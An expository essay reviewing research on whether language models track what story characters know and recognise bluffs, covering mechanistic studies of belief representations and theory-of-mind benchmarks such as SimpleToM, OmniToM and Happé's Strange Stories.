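Fiction has its own version of the problem in the unreliable narrator, a storyteller whose account the reader has reason to doubt. No sentence beginning "Halvor said" warns the reader, because the whole text is in the narrator's voice. Brei, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models*, collected 817 short first-person texts in a dataset called TUNA. Of these, 499 are excerpts from fiction, and the rest are blog posts, Reddit posts and hotel reviews. Ten annotators with a background in English literature labelled each text in three ways:

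- Whether the narrator has verbal tics that suggest uncertainty, such as "it was so long ago, it's hard to remember".
- Whether a second point of view casts doubt on the account. In one example, a narrator is about to sign what he thinks is an incredible offer when he overhears a judge calling the men behind it scammers. The other possibility is that the narrator describes his own unreliable past and gives no sign of having changed.
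- Whether the narrator fits a familiar unreliable type: the naïf, the madman, the rogue or the clown.

At least two annotators read each text, and their agreement was substantial, with Cohen's kappa between 0.71 and 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then tested six language models with and without examples, and further trained four of them on the fiction.

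They scored the results by macro F1, which combines precision and recall into one number for each label and then averages those numbers, so that rare labels count as much as common ones. The best scores by any model were 64 out of 100 on verbal tics, 36 on the second point of view and 31 on character types. Random guessing gives at most about 50, 33 and 20, because the tasks have two, three and five possible labels.

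On the second task, the best model barely beat guessing. This task is the closest of the three to checking a story for errors, because the text often contains two conflicting accounts and the model has to treat the conflict as evidence about the narrator. Extra characters seemed to make the task harder. In the tests of Mistral-7B, wrong answers outnumbered right ones once a text had two or more characters.

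These scores are weaker evidence about bluffs than they look. A phrase such as "I think" counts as a verbal tic, though plenty of truthful people use it, and a text may fit two character types about equally well. More importantly, Brei and colleagues leave out narrators who set out to mislead. They follow the critic Wayne Booth, who considers a narrator unreliable when he is mistaken about things or about himself, not when he consciously lies. Ugly Dave, the stockman who calls himself duke of everything, would not count as unreliable if he knows he is lying.

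The behavioural evidence on this first step covers a speaker reading aloud, speakers who are sincerely wrong and narrators who don't know they are unreliable, but no liars. The tests suggest that language models are better at separating words from facts when the text clearly marks the separation, as a worksheet does, than when they have to infer that it is needed.

### How a model looks up a belief

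A model that answers wrongly may have no record of a character's belief, or may have one and not use it. Researchers often can't tell which from its behaviour alone, but if the model is open-weight, they can also examine its internal workings.

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At every token, each layer updates a long list of numbers called activations. A process called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers test what particular activations do by running the model on two slightly different texts, copying some activations from one run into the other and seeing how the answer changes.

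Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, applied this method to three models, the largest of which was Llama-3.1-405B from Meta. Their stories are short and simple. Bob fills a jar with beer, for example, and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. The question is what one of them believes a container holds. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the answer takes shape in these stages:

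1. The model gives each character, container and drink an internal label for its position in the order of mention. Bob is the first character and beer the first drink. These labels appear in layers 20 to 34.
2. At the word for each drink, the model stores the labels of the character and container that go with it. The activations at "coffee" then hold a link between Carla, the cup and the second drink. This happens in layers 33 to 38.
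3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their labels reach the last token. Attention uses them to find the matching set and brings back the label "second drink".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses that label to fetch the word itself, "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call this kind of retrieval a lookback. The model keeps one copy of a label beside the stored information, like an address, and places another copy where it uses the information, as a pointer back to it.

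The best evidence for the account is that copying activations between two stories can produce an answer that is wrong in both. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. The researchers asked about Carla's cup in both stories and copied activations at the last token from the second story into the first. When they copied from layers after 56, the answer changed from coffee to tea, because the model had already retrieved the word. When they copied from layers 34 to 52, the answer became beer, because the activations at that stage held only the label "first drink", and the first drink in the first story is beer.

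Another lookback handles what characters can see. Unless the text says otherwise, Carla doesn't know what Bob put in his jar, and the model's instructions tell it to answer "unknown". If a sentence says that Carla can observe Bob's actions, the model creates a label for that sentence and later uses it to include Bob's information in what Carla knows. The model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink when the activations of such a sentence were copied into a story where Carla sees nothing.

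The lookback is useful to a model that reads from left to right and can't predict what it will be asked. The model stores information it can retrieve later, and works out who believes what when a question requires it. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this is why models learn to do it. A model checking a story may not work out what the characters believe, because a request to find errors doesn't mention beliefs.

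### The slot and the router

In Bob and Carla's story the characters may lack information, but the question never involves a character's belief that conflicts with a fact. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied such conflicts in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. A typical text reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes one of three sentences: "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or "The cup is". Their main experiments used versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

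Their basic experiment is a swap. The model reads that Anna believes the cup is blue, and answers "blue" when asked what she thinks. The researchers take a second text in which the colour is red, copy a small part of the model's activations from it into the first text and leave everything else alone. The answer changes to "red". In symbols, the swap is

> h_new = h + R Rᵀ (h_donor − h)

where h is the list of activations in the blue text and h_donor the corresponding list in the red text. The columns of R are a few directions, eight in some of these experiments, which a search procedure finds by trying to make the swap work. Multiplying by R Rᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along those directions. If changing so little turns blue into red, the colour that controls the answer must be stored there. Steele and colleagues call this store the value slot.

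A belief does not have its own slot, separate from the one for facts. The researchers found the directions using questions about Anna's belief, then applied the same swap to questions about reality. The swap changed those answers almost as well, with 89% to 95% of its full effect. The slot holds a colour but doesn't determine whether that colour answers a question about Anna's belief or about reality.

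That decision happens at the end of the question, in a part of the activations that the researchers call the router. To isolate it, they took this part from a text about a different object and colour, such as one in which Ben believes that a hat is green. They inserted it into a question about the cup that the model would normally answer with the real colour, red. The answer would become green if the inserted part carried a colour, but blue, the colour in Anna's belief, if it carried only an instruction to report the belief. It became blue every time. The corresponding part from a text about reality changed answers about Anna's belief from blue to red.

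The model relies on both a belief router and a reality router, which are largely separate. When the researchers removed the belief router from OLMo-2, its accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 96% to zero, as its answers shifted towards the real colour. Removing the reality router reduced its accuracy on questions about reality from 100% to 2%.

When the question was just "The cup is", with no mention of Anna or reality, all the models favoured the real colour, giving it in 75% to 100% of cases. They default to reality and give Anna's belief when the question is about what she believes.

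One version of Qwen2.5 still encoded whose colour was whose. A simple classifier could tell from the activations at a colour word whether the word came from the clause about belief or the clause about reality, with perfect accuracy in layers 1 to 28. But the slot that controls the answer doesn't use this information to choose between the colours.

Halvor's beliefs are harder to find than Anna's, because the tale never says what he believes about the bear. Steele and colleagues also tested unstated beliefs. In their test, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna paint it, so the model has to infer that Carol thinks the cup is blue. When the researchers changed the text so that Carol saw Ben instead, the model's answer changed in about 99% of cases. The model stores beliefs it infers this way in much the same slot as beliefs the text states.

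The models sometimes failed to use an ability they had. When the prompt said that Ben thinks the cup is blue and that Anna knows it is red, the basic 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 correctly answered what Anna thinks Ben thinks only 9% of the time. It mostly gave the real colour. A version of the same model trained to follow instructions was right 94% of the time. The basic version reached 100% when the prompt spelled out the two steps, first Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it. Steele and colleagues conclude that the basic version had the ability but lacked a cue to use it.

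### Paintings, dreams and reported speech

Halvor makes the claim about the kittens, but only the trolls believe it. The work on belief therefore doesn't establish whether the same mechanism applies to speech. It also doesn't cover fiction, and every statement in a folk tale is fictional. A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), extended the experiments to paintings, films, dreams, the past, hypothetical situations and reported speech. For example, a cup might be blue in reality but green in a painting or a hypothetical situation.

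The researchers found the directions that control the answer in one kind of context and tried them, unchanged, in the others. To compare the results they calculated a transfer index:

> (success in the other context − success of random directions) / (success in the original context − success of random directions)

An index of 0 means the directions work no better than random ones, and 1 means they work as well in the new context as in their original one. Three models with about 3 billion parameters scored 0.73, 0.89 and 0.71. The researchers had decided beforehand to count 0.7 or more as evidence of a shared mechanism. The same router seems to handle beliefs, fictions, hypotheticals and past times, although directions found with paintings transferred less well.

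There is less evidence for reported speech. The models kept the reported colour apart from the real one, and their internal code for reported speech resembled their code for belief more than their codes for the other contexts. But the swaps used to calculate the transfer index covered a smaller set of contexts, and Steele and colleagues do not name speech among them. Their work therefore suggests, but does not show, that a model handles "Halvor says the cat is at home" much as it handles "Halvor believes the cat is at home".

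If so, the resemblance may cause trouble, because a liar's words differ from his beliefs. A reader of Halvor's answer has to keep track of three things, where the cup texts usually require only two: the cat is absent in the story, Halvor believes it is absent, and he says it is present.

In another experiment in the companion paper, a model reads an object's colour and a sorting rule that gives blue and green things to Anna and red and brown things to Ben. Swapping one set of directions in Qwen2.5-3B always changed the colour the model reported but never changed who it said should get the object, which a different set of directions controlled. The separation was less clean in a second model, and a third could not apply the rule at all. Where the separation holds, a model can report one value while reasoning with another, so even when it states a fact correctly, its other judgements may not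 rest on that fact.

### A hypothesis about requests for contradictions

Together, these experiments suggest how a capable model might misread a bluff. A model selects a character's perspective when a question calls for it and otherwise answers about reality. The request "Identify any continuity errors in this story" mentions nobody's perspective. If models treat it like the bare question about the cup, they may never retrieve what Halvor knows, even though they could report it if asked. They would then read his answer as a factual statement about a cat, and it would contradict the rest of the story.

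This explanation is a hypothesis. These experiments show only that its parts exist in some models, because none of them includes a bluff or requires a model to find an error.

The default to reality cannot be the whole explanation either. In the cup texts, it leads the model to give the true colour despite Anna's mistaken belief. In Halvor's case, the same default would lead the model to conclude that the bear has gone, and give it no reason to treat his claim as true. Something else must explain why the model accepts the claim, and one candidate is the lack of a competing statement. The cup texts include both colours, but no sentence in the folk tale explicitly states that there is no cat under Halvor's stove a year later. His claim is the only explicit statement on the subject, so a model may treat it as fact because the text contains no explicit alternative.

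Chatbots also write long answers, and each new word gives the model another chance to select a perspective. If the model writes "Halvor tells the troll that", those words may lead it to treat what follows as Halvor's version. The wording of the request would then matter less than in the cup experiments, where the model supplies a single word.

Text length and model size are further reasons for caution. The cup texts are two or three short sentences long, and the stories about Bob and Carla are only a little longer. A typical folk tale in FlawedFictions is far longer than either. Steele and colleagues worked mainly with models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Prakash and colleagues found lookbacks in much larger models but did not test the router. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which misread Halvor, is not open-weight, so outside researchers can't repeat the swaps on it.

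Researchers could test this directly in an open-weight model that makes the same mistake. They could take the belief router from an unrelated text and insert it where the model assesses Halvor's answer. If the model then stopped reporting an error about the cat, the missing perspective would be a likely cause. If it still reported one, the fault would more likely lie in a later step, such as working out why Halvor would lie.

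## Tracking what each character knows, and using it

A model that misreads Halvor's bluff may have no usable record of what the troll doesn't know, or it may have one and not use it when looking for errors. Researchers try to distinguish these two cases by asking several questions about the same story, or by giving the model a hint and seeing whether the mistake disappears.

### Mark, his dog and the injured stranger

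Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, gave models two tasks of this sort. In action prediction, the model reads a short story and chooses what a character will do next. In one story, Mark throws a stick into the trees for his dog, Rufus. Deeper in the brush, Rufus stops beside a person who is bleeding and barely conscious. Mark checks the time and calls the dog's name. The model must choose whether Mark will look for Rufus or call 911. The right answer is that he will look for Rufus, because only the reader and the dog know about the injured person so far.

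In the detection task, the story instead includes a character who acts on knowledge he can't have, as Mark would if he hurried into the brush and called 911 without having seen or heard anything. The model must say whether the story has a logical error and, if so, quote the sentences responsible. This is the same task as in FlawedFictions, but with only one kind of error.

Yang and colleagues collected 500 stories from two fiction websites. GPT-5 shortened them, picked or invented a fact that some character could not know, and wrote the questions and the flawed versions. Human annotators then corrected about 40% of the results. They also deleted any explicit statement that a character did not know something, so that a model would have to infer it from the situation. The action stories average 93 words, and the 1,000 detection stories average 601. Half of the detection stories have no flaw.

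| | Action prediction | Detection | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 60% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 57% | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 68% | 0.59 |
| Humans | 92% | 76% | 0.72 |

Guessing would give 50% on the first two measures. The localisation score for a flawed story is the number of words that the model's quotation shares with the planted error, divided by the number of words in either. A sound story earns full marks if the model reports nothing. As in FlawedFictions, always answering "no error" would score 0.50, which GPT-5.4 barely beats and Gemini 3 Pro doesn't reach. (The models also differ greatly in whether they do better on sound or flawed stories, which these totals hide.)

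The human scores are rough, because they come from two people and 50 questions per task. Chance could explain the eight-point gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and the humans on detection, but it could not easily explain the 23-point gap on action prediction. Most of the other models were close to guessing on action prediction, and GPT-4o scored 49%. More reasoning made little difference. GPT-5 scored 57% at its lowest reasoning setting and 58% at its highest.

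The models' explanations show how they can treat a character as knowing something only the reader has been told. In one story, a soldier called David comes home after two years and meets his girlfriend at the village fair. She has met someone else and plans to break up with him, but she has told nobody. The models were asked whether David would go ahead with his public proposal. GPT-5 answered that he would put it off, because a proposal would be "risky and out of step with the mood". GPT-4o thought he would sense the shift in her feelings. Neither model claimed that David knew her secret, but both predicted that he would act as if he did. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 noted that he was unaware of her plan and correctly answered that he would propose.

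Those two models failed on another story, in which the narrator stands in an alien control room in front of a green button. He can't read the symbols on it, which mean "Double-press Recall". All six models whose answers Yang and colleagues print, including Claude Opus 4.5, had him press the button twice to escape. DeepSeek-R1 reached this answer after about 2,100 tokens of reasoning. The story is slightly unfair, because the narrator himself tells the reader what the symbols mean, which he must have found out later. But he also says plainly that he can't read them and has no manual.

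### Telling the models what to look for

The default test instructions don't mention characters' knowledge. Yang and colleagues repeated both tasks with an instruction to focus on it. Accuracy rose by an average of 14.8 percentage points on action prediction and 12.6 on detection, and GPT-5.4 gained the most. The best score on action prediction was 85%, still below the 92% that human readers scored without the instruction.

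They also split the detection task into parts. To find the error in a flawed story, a model has to find the sentence that introduces the secret fact, find the action that depends on it, realise that characters' knowledge needs checking, and then check it. The researchers did the first three steps for the model one at a time, first highlighting the action, then the secret fact as well, and finally adding the instruction to check characters' knowledge. The table gives the localisation scores on flawed stories alone.

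| | No help | Action highlighted | Action and fact highlighted | Both highlighted, plus instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Average of all 14 models | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Humans | 0.61 | – | 0.86 | – |

Highlighting alone more than doubled the average score, so Yang and colleagues undersell it a little when they say it brought no clear improvement. But GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 still missed most of the errors with both passages highlighted, while humans scored 0.86. One more instruction doubled or nearly tripled the models' scores, so much of their trouble was in recognising that they needed to check what the characters knew.

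Yang and colleagues conclude that language models do not yet understand how people's actions depend on what they know. Their results also fit the milder conclusion that a model that improves this much after a short instruction could probably already work out some of what Mark can see from the path, since the instruction doesn't tell it. The researchers come close to this view when they write that models "do not pay much attention to knowledge states in their default setting".

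However, the gains may overstate the hidden ability. In action prediction, the correct option is always the one that ignores the secret fact, so telling the model to consider what the characters know nearly reveals the answer. The highlighting experiment uses only flawed stories, so a model would also score higher if it just became more willing to report errors. The 12.6-point gain on detection is more convincing because half of those stories have no flaws.

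### A witch's lie and a duke's mistake

This benchmark can't measure how often models misread bluffs, because its makers excluded bluffs from the planted errors. The prompt for writing flawed stories rules out any error that would disappear if the character were only pretending to know something. Annotators also rejected cases that a lie could explain, and had the passage rewritten before the story was given to any model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to make the same judgement about Halvor.

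Still, one of the printed examples includes a lie that was already part of the plot. Agatha, an old woman in the forest, tells a little girl, Beatrice, that she is not a witch. In the last paragraph, Agatha's fire flares up when she flicks her fingers. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all noticed the mismatch while checking the story and accepted it. Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned that "characters can deceive other characters", and GPT-5 gave Agatha a motive, which was to protect herself and the child.

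So these newer models can recognise a lie during an ordinary search for errors, without being asked about anyone's beliefs. Agatha's lie is easier to recognise than Halvor's because the ending proves her denial false and shows her resolving to be more careful next time, whereas Halvor's tale never states that he has no cat. This is also only one story, chosen to illustrate something else.

The human reader caught an error that all three models missed. Beatrice privately thinks of her chores as "secret witch training with the mysterious woman". When the Duke finds her in the forest, he uses those exact words, although the story never shows him hearing them. A reader could suppose that Beatrice had told him, which would be an unreported event of the kind that could have given Halvor the bear. The benchmark counts the Duke's line as an error because nothing in the text suggests that anyone told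 him. Readers can reasonably disagree about cases like this, which may be one reason humans scored only 76% on detection.

### Mary and the mouldy crisps

The tasks about Mark and the Duke never ask directly what a character knows. A model's failure could therefore begin with not knowing, or come later. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, built a benchmark that separates the two by asking three matched questions about each story. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are these:

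1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
2. Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
3. Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The first question tests explicit theory of mind, the ability to name a character's mental state when asked. The other two test applied theory of mind, the ability to use that mental state, without being prompted, to predict or judge behaviour. Anyone who answers the first question correctly knows enough to answer the other two.

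The benchmark has 1,147 stories, each two sentences long. They cover ten everyday situations, such as second-hand sales, locked phones and opaque containers, in which one person lacks a piece of information. Language models wrote the stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three annotators all approved. The stories avoid words such as "see" and "notice", which might cue a model to track what a character perceives.

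Later versions of the study cover 21 models, up to GPT-5. Guessing gives 50% on every question.

| | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet misread the merchant and Halvor. Both nearly always said that Mary didn't know about the mould, but usually still called her purchase unreasonable. GPT-4o's score of 15% on a question with two possible answers is too low to come from guessing. The model was judging Mary by the facts in the story instead of by what she knew.

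The third question is the closest to checking a story for errors, because a checker also has to decide whether a character's actions make sense given what that character knew. A model that judges Mary unreasonable for buying mouldy crisps may well also object when Halvor talks about a bear that has gone. The parallel is loose, because Mary is honestly mistaken while Halvor is bluffing. "Reasonable" is also vague, and a model might take the question to be whether buying the crisps turned out well, but Gu and colleagues find that people answer the three questions more consistently than the models do.

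In one wrong answer, GPT-4o failed to account for what a character knew, even though it had been told to think step by step. Emily has a highly venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the box towards the community garden. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control. It reasoned about what he would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake inside, but didn't explain how he could know.

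Gu and colleagues then put the first question and the model's own answer into the prompt before asking the second or third. With this reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judging it. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state added only about two points to each when placed in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any question). Because the reminder repeats the model's own answer, the improvement can't come from new information about Mary. This is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at least, already had the ability but wasn't using it.

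The reminder helped GPT-4o less, raising its score on behaviour from 49.5% to 82.8% but its score on judgement only from 15.3% to 42.2%. Even when reminded of its own statement that Mary was unaware, GPT-4o called her purchase unreasonable more often than not.

A score near 100% on the first question doesn't by itself show that a model can tell who knows from who doesn't. The main character in every SimpleToM story is unaware of the key fact, so a model that always answered "no" would get 100%. Some models may be doing something like this. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, scored 91.8% on awareness, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%, and both were at the level of guessing on judgement. This matters less for the stronger models, because other tests also find that they answer direct questions about beliefs well.

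There are few results for models released since mid-2026. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) ran 891 SimpleToM questions on two fairly new models. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 49.7%, its lowest result on any of nine theory-of-mind benchmarks, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 67.0%. GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, scored 55.2% on the same questions, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee a good score. These scores combine all question types, so they don't show whether the newer models fail at naming mental states or at using them. The models also had to return only the label of an option, and neither is the strongest its developer has released.

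### Missing capacity or unused competence

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, turned the difference between the questions into a measure:

> gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

Their clearest case is Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. On SimpleToM, it named mental states correctly 99.4% of the time but predicted behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Because it was nearly always right about mental states and usually wrong on the other two questions, its average of 51.5% over all three could be mistaken for guessing.

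Saxena and colleagues propose two hypotheses about such a gap. The first, capacity limitation, is that the model lacks some of the reasoning needed to get from "Mary doesn't know about the mould" to "Mary will pay". The second, latent competence, is that the model has the relevant social knowledge but doesn't apply it consistently in ordinary use. If the second is right, a better prompt may be enough, but a missing capacity requires better training.

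To choose between them, the researchers measured how much of the lost accuracy different kinds of help recovered. They used three fairly small models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-oss-20B) and four benchmarks. When they reminded Llama-3.1-8B of its own answer about the character's awareness, its accuracy on behaviour rose from 28.9% to 63.2%. They also briefly trained a small set of added parameters before each question, using a similar question and its answer. With both the reminder and the training, accuracy reached 69.7%, so most of the gain came from the reminder.

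This recovery shows that the ordinary test understated what the model could do, but not that the model already had everything it needed. The extra training and the worked examples supply answers, and a model can learn from these which kind of answer tends to be right without learning anything about minds. Something like this may have happened when Saxena and colleagues put one answered behaviour question into Llama's prompt. Its accuracy on behaviour rose to 66.0%, but on judgement it fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. A model that had started to reason from Mary's point of view should have improved on both.

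The reminder is better evidence because it adds no answers from outside. But it also signals that awareness is relevant, and noticing that may be part of the missing skill. Llama's score rose from 28.9% to 63.2%. It had been reliably predicting what a fully informed person would do and mostly stopped, but the new score was still only 13 points better than guessing.

If a model doesn't recover with one hint, that doesn't prove it lacks the ability either, because another hint might help. GPT-oss-20B judged only 3.1% of actions correctly without help and 17.6% with a reminder, but worked examples from unrelated scenarios raised the figure to 42.2%. That is still below chance, though far above the result with the reminder.

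The idea that models have the competence but don't use it is hardest to reconcile with a result from DynToM, a benchmark that tests how well models track characters' changing mental states. In one of its stories, a hotel's business analyst suspects some guests, learns that they were on a scavenger hunt, and then begins to suspect the staff. The questions ask how his beliefs shift over five scenes. Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table with the correct belief, emotion, intention and action for each scene. Overall accuracy rose only from 35.7% to 42.2% for Qwen, from 19.7% to 22.0% for Llama and from 13.0% to 14.5% for GPT-oss, on questions with seven or eight options. These models couldn't reliably use an accurate record even when they were given one, so they needed more than a reminder to consider what the character was thinking.

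The figures also depend on how researchers score the answers. Gu and colleagues had models reply with a letter, while Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities models gave each possible answer. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 23.4% on judgement in the first study and 74.0% in the second, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54.6% to 26.2%. Because the scores differ this much, a single score for a small model is weak evidence of what it can do. Comparisons before and after a reminder are more reliable because the method stays the same.

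Other work suggests that models do keep some record of what each character knows. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, found parts of Qwen2.5-14B that track whether a representation, such as a belief or an old photograph, still matches the world. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026), models had to choose actions based on what a teammate knew. When asked directly, models that answered without reasoning first were right about the teammate's knowledge 95.0% of the time and about the content of a teammate's false belief 99.7% of the time. In *PICTURE* (2026), models were better at withholding facts a character did not know after writing out what that character did not know.

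For short stories with one ignorant character, then, models' failure to use an ability they have explains more of the evidence, especially for stronger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Halvor's tale is longer, and it is harder because the model has to track two sides at once. Its difficulty may fall somewhere between that of Mary's crisps and the hotel analyst. None of the three models that Saxena and colleagues tested has more than about 20 billion parameters, so their results can't settle how well a larger model would do.

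### Listing every belief in a story

A model can also give the right answer from a faulty record. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly predict that Bob will look in the box but get wrong what Bob thinks Alice believes. Bob missed the move, so he should think Alice still believes the ball is in the box. The usual question about where Bob will look doesn't reveal this mistake, which involves a second-order belief like the one Halvor's bluff depends on.

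*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks models for the whole record of who believes what. In the first stage, a model reads a short story and lists its facts, then what each character believes, then what the characters believe about each other's beliefs. In the second, it receives a finished list and gives each entry seven labels, including whether the belief is true, how the character came to hold it, and whether it is private, shared by some characters or known to all. The benchmark has 895 stories and 22,343 entries.

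Gemini 2.5 Pro made the best lists, scoring 61.6 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision and recall. All nine models in this stage were better at listing facts than at listing what individual characters believed about them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78 on facts and 53 on beliefs, and Mistral-Small, an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters, scored 86 and 42. So the models had usually read the story correctly but had more trouble working out which parts of it each character knew.

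The labelling results support the same conclusion. The models correctly labelled who had access to a piece of information between 56% and 75% of the time, where always choosing the most common label would give 50%. Mistral-Small scored highest on this label but recognised only about 10% of the beliefs that some characters shared and others did not. Halvor's tale depends on a similar division of knowledge, because the trolls know about the chase but not about the bear's owner.

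These results seem at odds with the near-perfect awareness scores on SimpleToM, partly because the tasks differ. A question about whether Mary knows about the mould points the model to one person and one fact, while OmniToM requires it to choose which beliefs to list. A missing entry may only mean that the model treated the belief as unimportant. Wrong entries are more informative, and Bawatneh and colleagues found some in stories where the model had answered every ordinary question correctly. One kind of mistake was to list a character as knowing about an event that happened while he was away.

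The scores are approximate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and its lists had scored only 72.9 against human-written ones in a trial on 21 stories. GPT-5 decided which entries matched. When Bawatneh and colleagues replaced it with a Llama model, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, although GPT-5 had agreed with human judges more often. The models' ranking changed little, and the difference between facts and beliefs is too large and too consistent for the choice of judge alone to explain.

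One of the seven labels marks beliefs shaped by lying, concealment or deliberate misdirection, such as a false belief that one character has planted in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 96% of the 1,034 beliefs with this label, and GPT-5 recognised 75%. The open-weight models ranged from 36% for Qwen3-32B down to 2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Most of them labelled nearly everything neutral, which is usually correct because more than nine in ten entries are neutral. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite error, giving about 13% of the neutral beliefs a non-neutral label.

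A strong model can therefore often tell that a belief comes from deception, at least when "deceptive" is one of four labels it can choose. The model that checked Halvor's tale had no such list. It also had to explain why a farmer cutting wood would invent seven kittens, which choosing a label doesn't require.

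## Inferring why a character would say something false

Knowing that a statement is false doesn't explain why somebody made it. Happé (1994), in *An Advanced Test of Theory of Mind*, gives the example of a person who finds a friend's new dress hideous but calls it nice. She may want to spare her friend's feelings or mislead her friend into looking awful in it, or she may be sarcastic or joking. She is lying in the first two cases, because she wants her friend to believe her, but not in the other two, because she expects her friend to see that she doesn't mean it.

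A reader who realizes that Halvor has no big cat still has to work out what he wants the troll to believe and what he gains if the troll believes it. Without a motive to explain it, his false answer looks the same as a careless author's mistake.

Psychologists have tested this step with short stories since the 1990s. Language models now do well on those stories, yet one model misread Halvor.

### Happé's Strange Stories

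Happé's Strange Stories test has 24 short stories, two for each of 12 reasons people say things they don't literally mean. Two questions follow each story: "Was it true, what X said?" and "Why did X say that?" The table compares three of the stories with Halvor's tale.

| Story | Was it true? | What is the hearer meant to believe? | Why say it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie: Anna breaks a vase and tells her mother that the dog did it | No | The dog broke it | To avoid blame |
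| White lie: Helen wanted a rabbit, gets encyclopedias and says they are just what she wanted | No | She is pleased | To spare her parents' feelings |
| Double bluff: a prisoner of war tells his captors where his army's tanks are | Yes | The tanks are somewhere else | To protect the tanks |
| Halvor's answer to the troll | No | The big cat is at home with seven kittens | To keep the trolls away |

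*A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior* (Hao and Liu, 2016) reprints the double bluff story. The Red army has captured a Blue army soldier and knows that the Blue army's tanks are either by the sea or in the mountains. His captors are certain that he will lie. The tanks are in the mountains, and he says so, expecting his captors to disbelieve him and search the coast.

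If p is what the speaker says, Halvor believes ¬p and wants the trolls to believe p. A double bluff reverses this:

> The prisoner believes p, and the prisoner intends that his captors believe ¬p.

The prisoner is trying to deceive his captors, but he isn't lying, because he believes what he says. He also isn't bluffing in the sense used for Halvor, because he doesn't pretend to be strong.

Happé used the first question to check whether a person understood that the words don't match the facts. When the autistic participants and those with learning disabilities got it wrong, they heard the story again until they understood. The second question tests whether the person can find a reason that fits the story. Saying that Anna was only joking about the dog would count as wrong, because nothing in the story supports it.

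On the first question, 63 of the 73 participants got all 24 answers right at the first attempt, and the rest got 22 or 23. The groups differed more on the second question. Adults averaged 23.7 correct explanations and children aged six to nine averaged 21.0, while 18 autistic participants who had passed simpler tests of false belief averaged 15.7.

These autistic participants mentioned thoughts and feelings about as often as the children did, but the ones they chose fitted the story less often. One member of another autistic group explained 15 of the 24 stories by saying the character was having a joke. *The Strange Stories Test*, a replication with autistic adults, found that their answers tended to focus on the utterance in isolation. So the second question tests whether a person can choose the right motive for the situation, which takes more than being able to talk about motives. Language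 models write fluently about motives whether or not they have chosen the right one.

Happé accepted some answers that don't mention anyone's mental state. Asked why a boy calls a dog an elephant, for example, a person could say he is joking, but "the dog is big like an elephant" also counted as correct. Psychologists disagree about what the test measures in people. *What does the Strange Stories test measure?* (2023) notes that recent analyses cast doubt on its links with other tests of the same skill.

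### Models that pass the test

In 2023, GPT-4 scored significantly higher than people on the Strange Stories, GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from people, and LLaMA2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, scored lower. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) reported these results in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. They gave each model the Strange Stories and four other tests, running each test in 15 separate chats, and about 50 people took each test for comparison.

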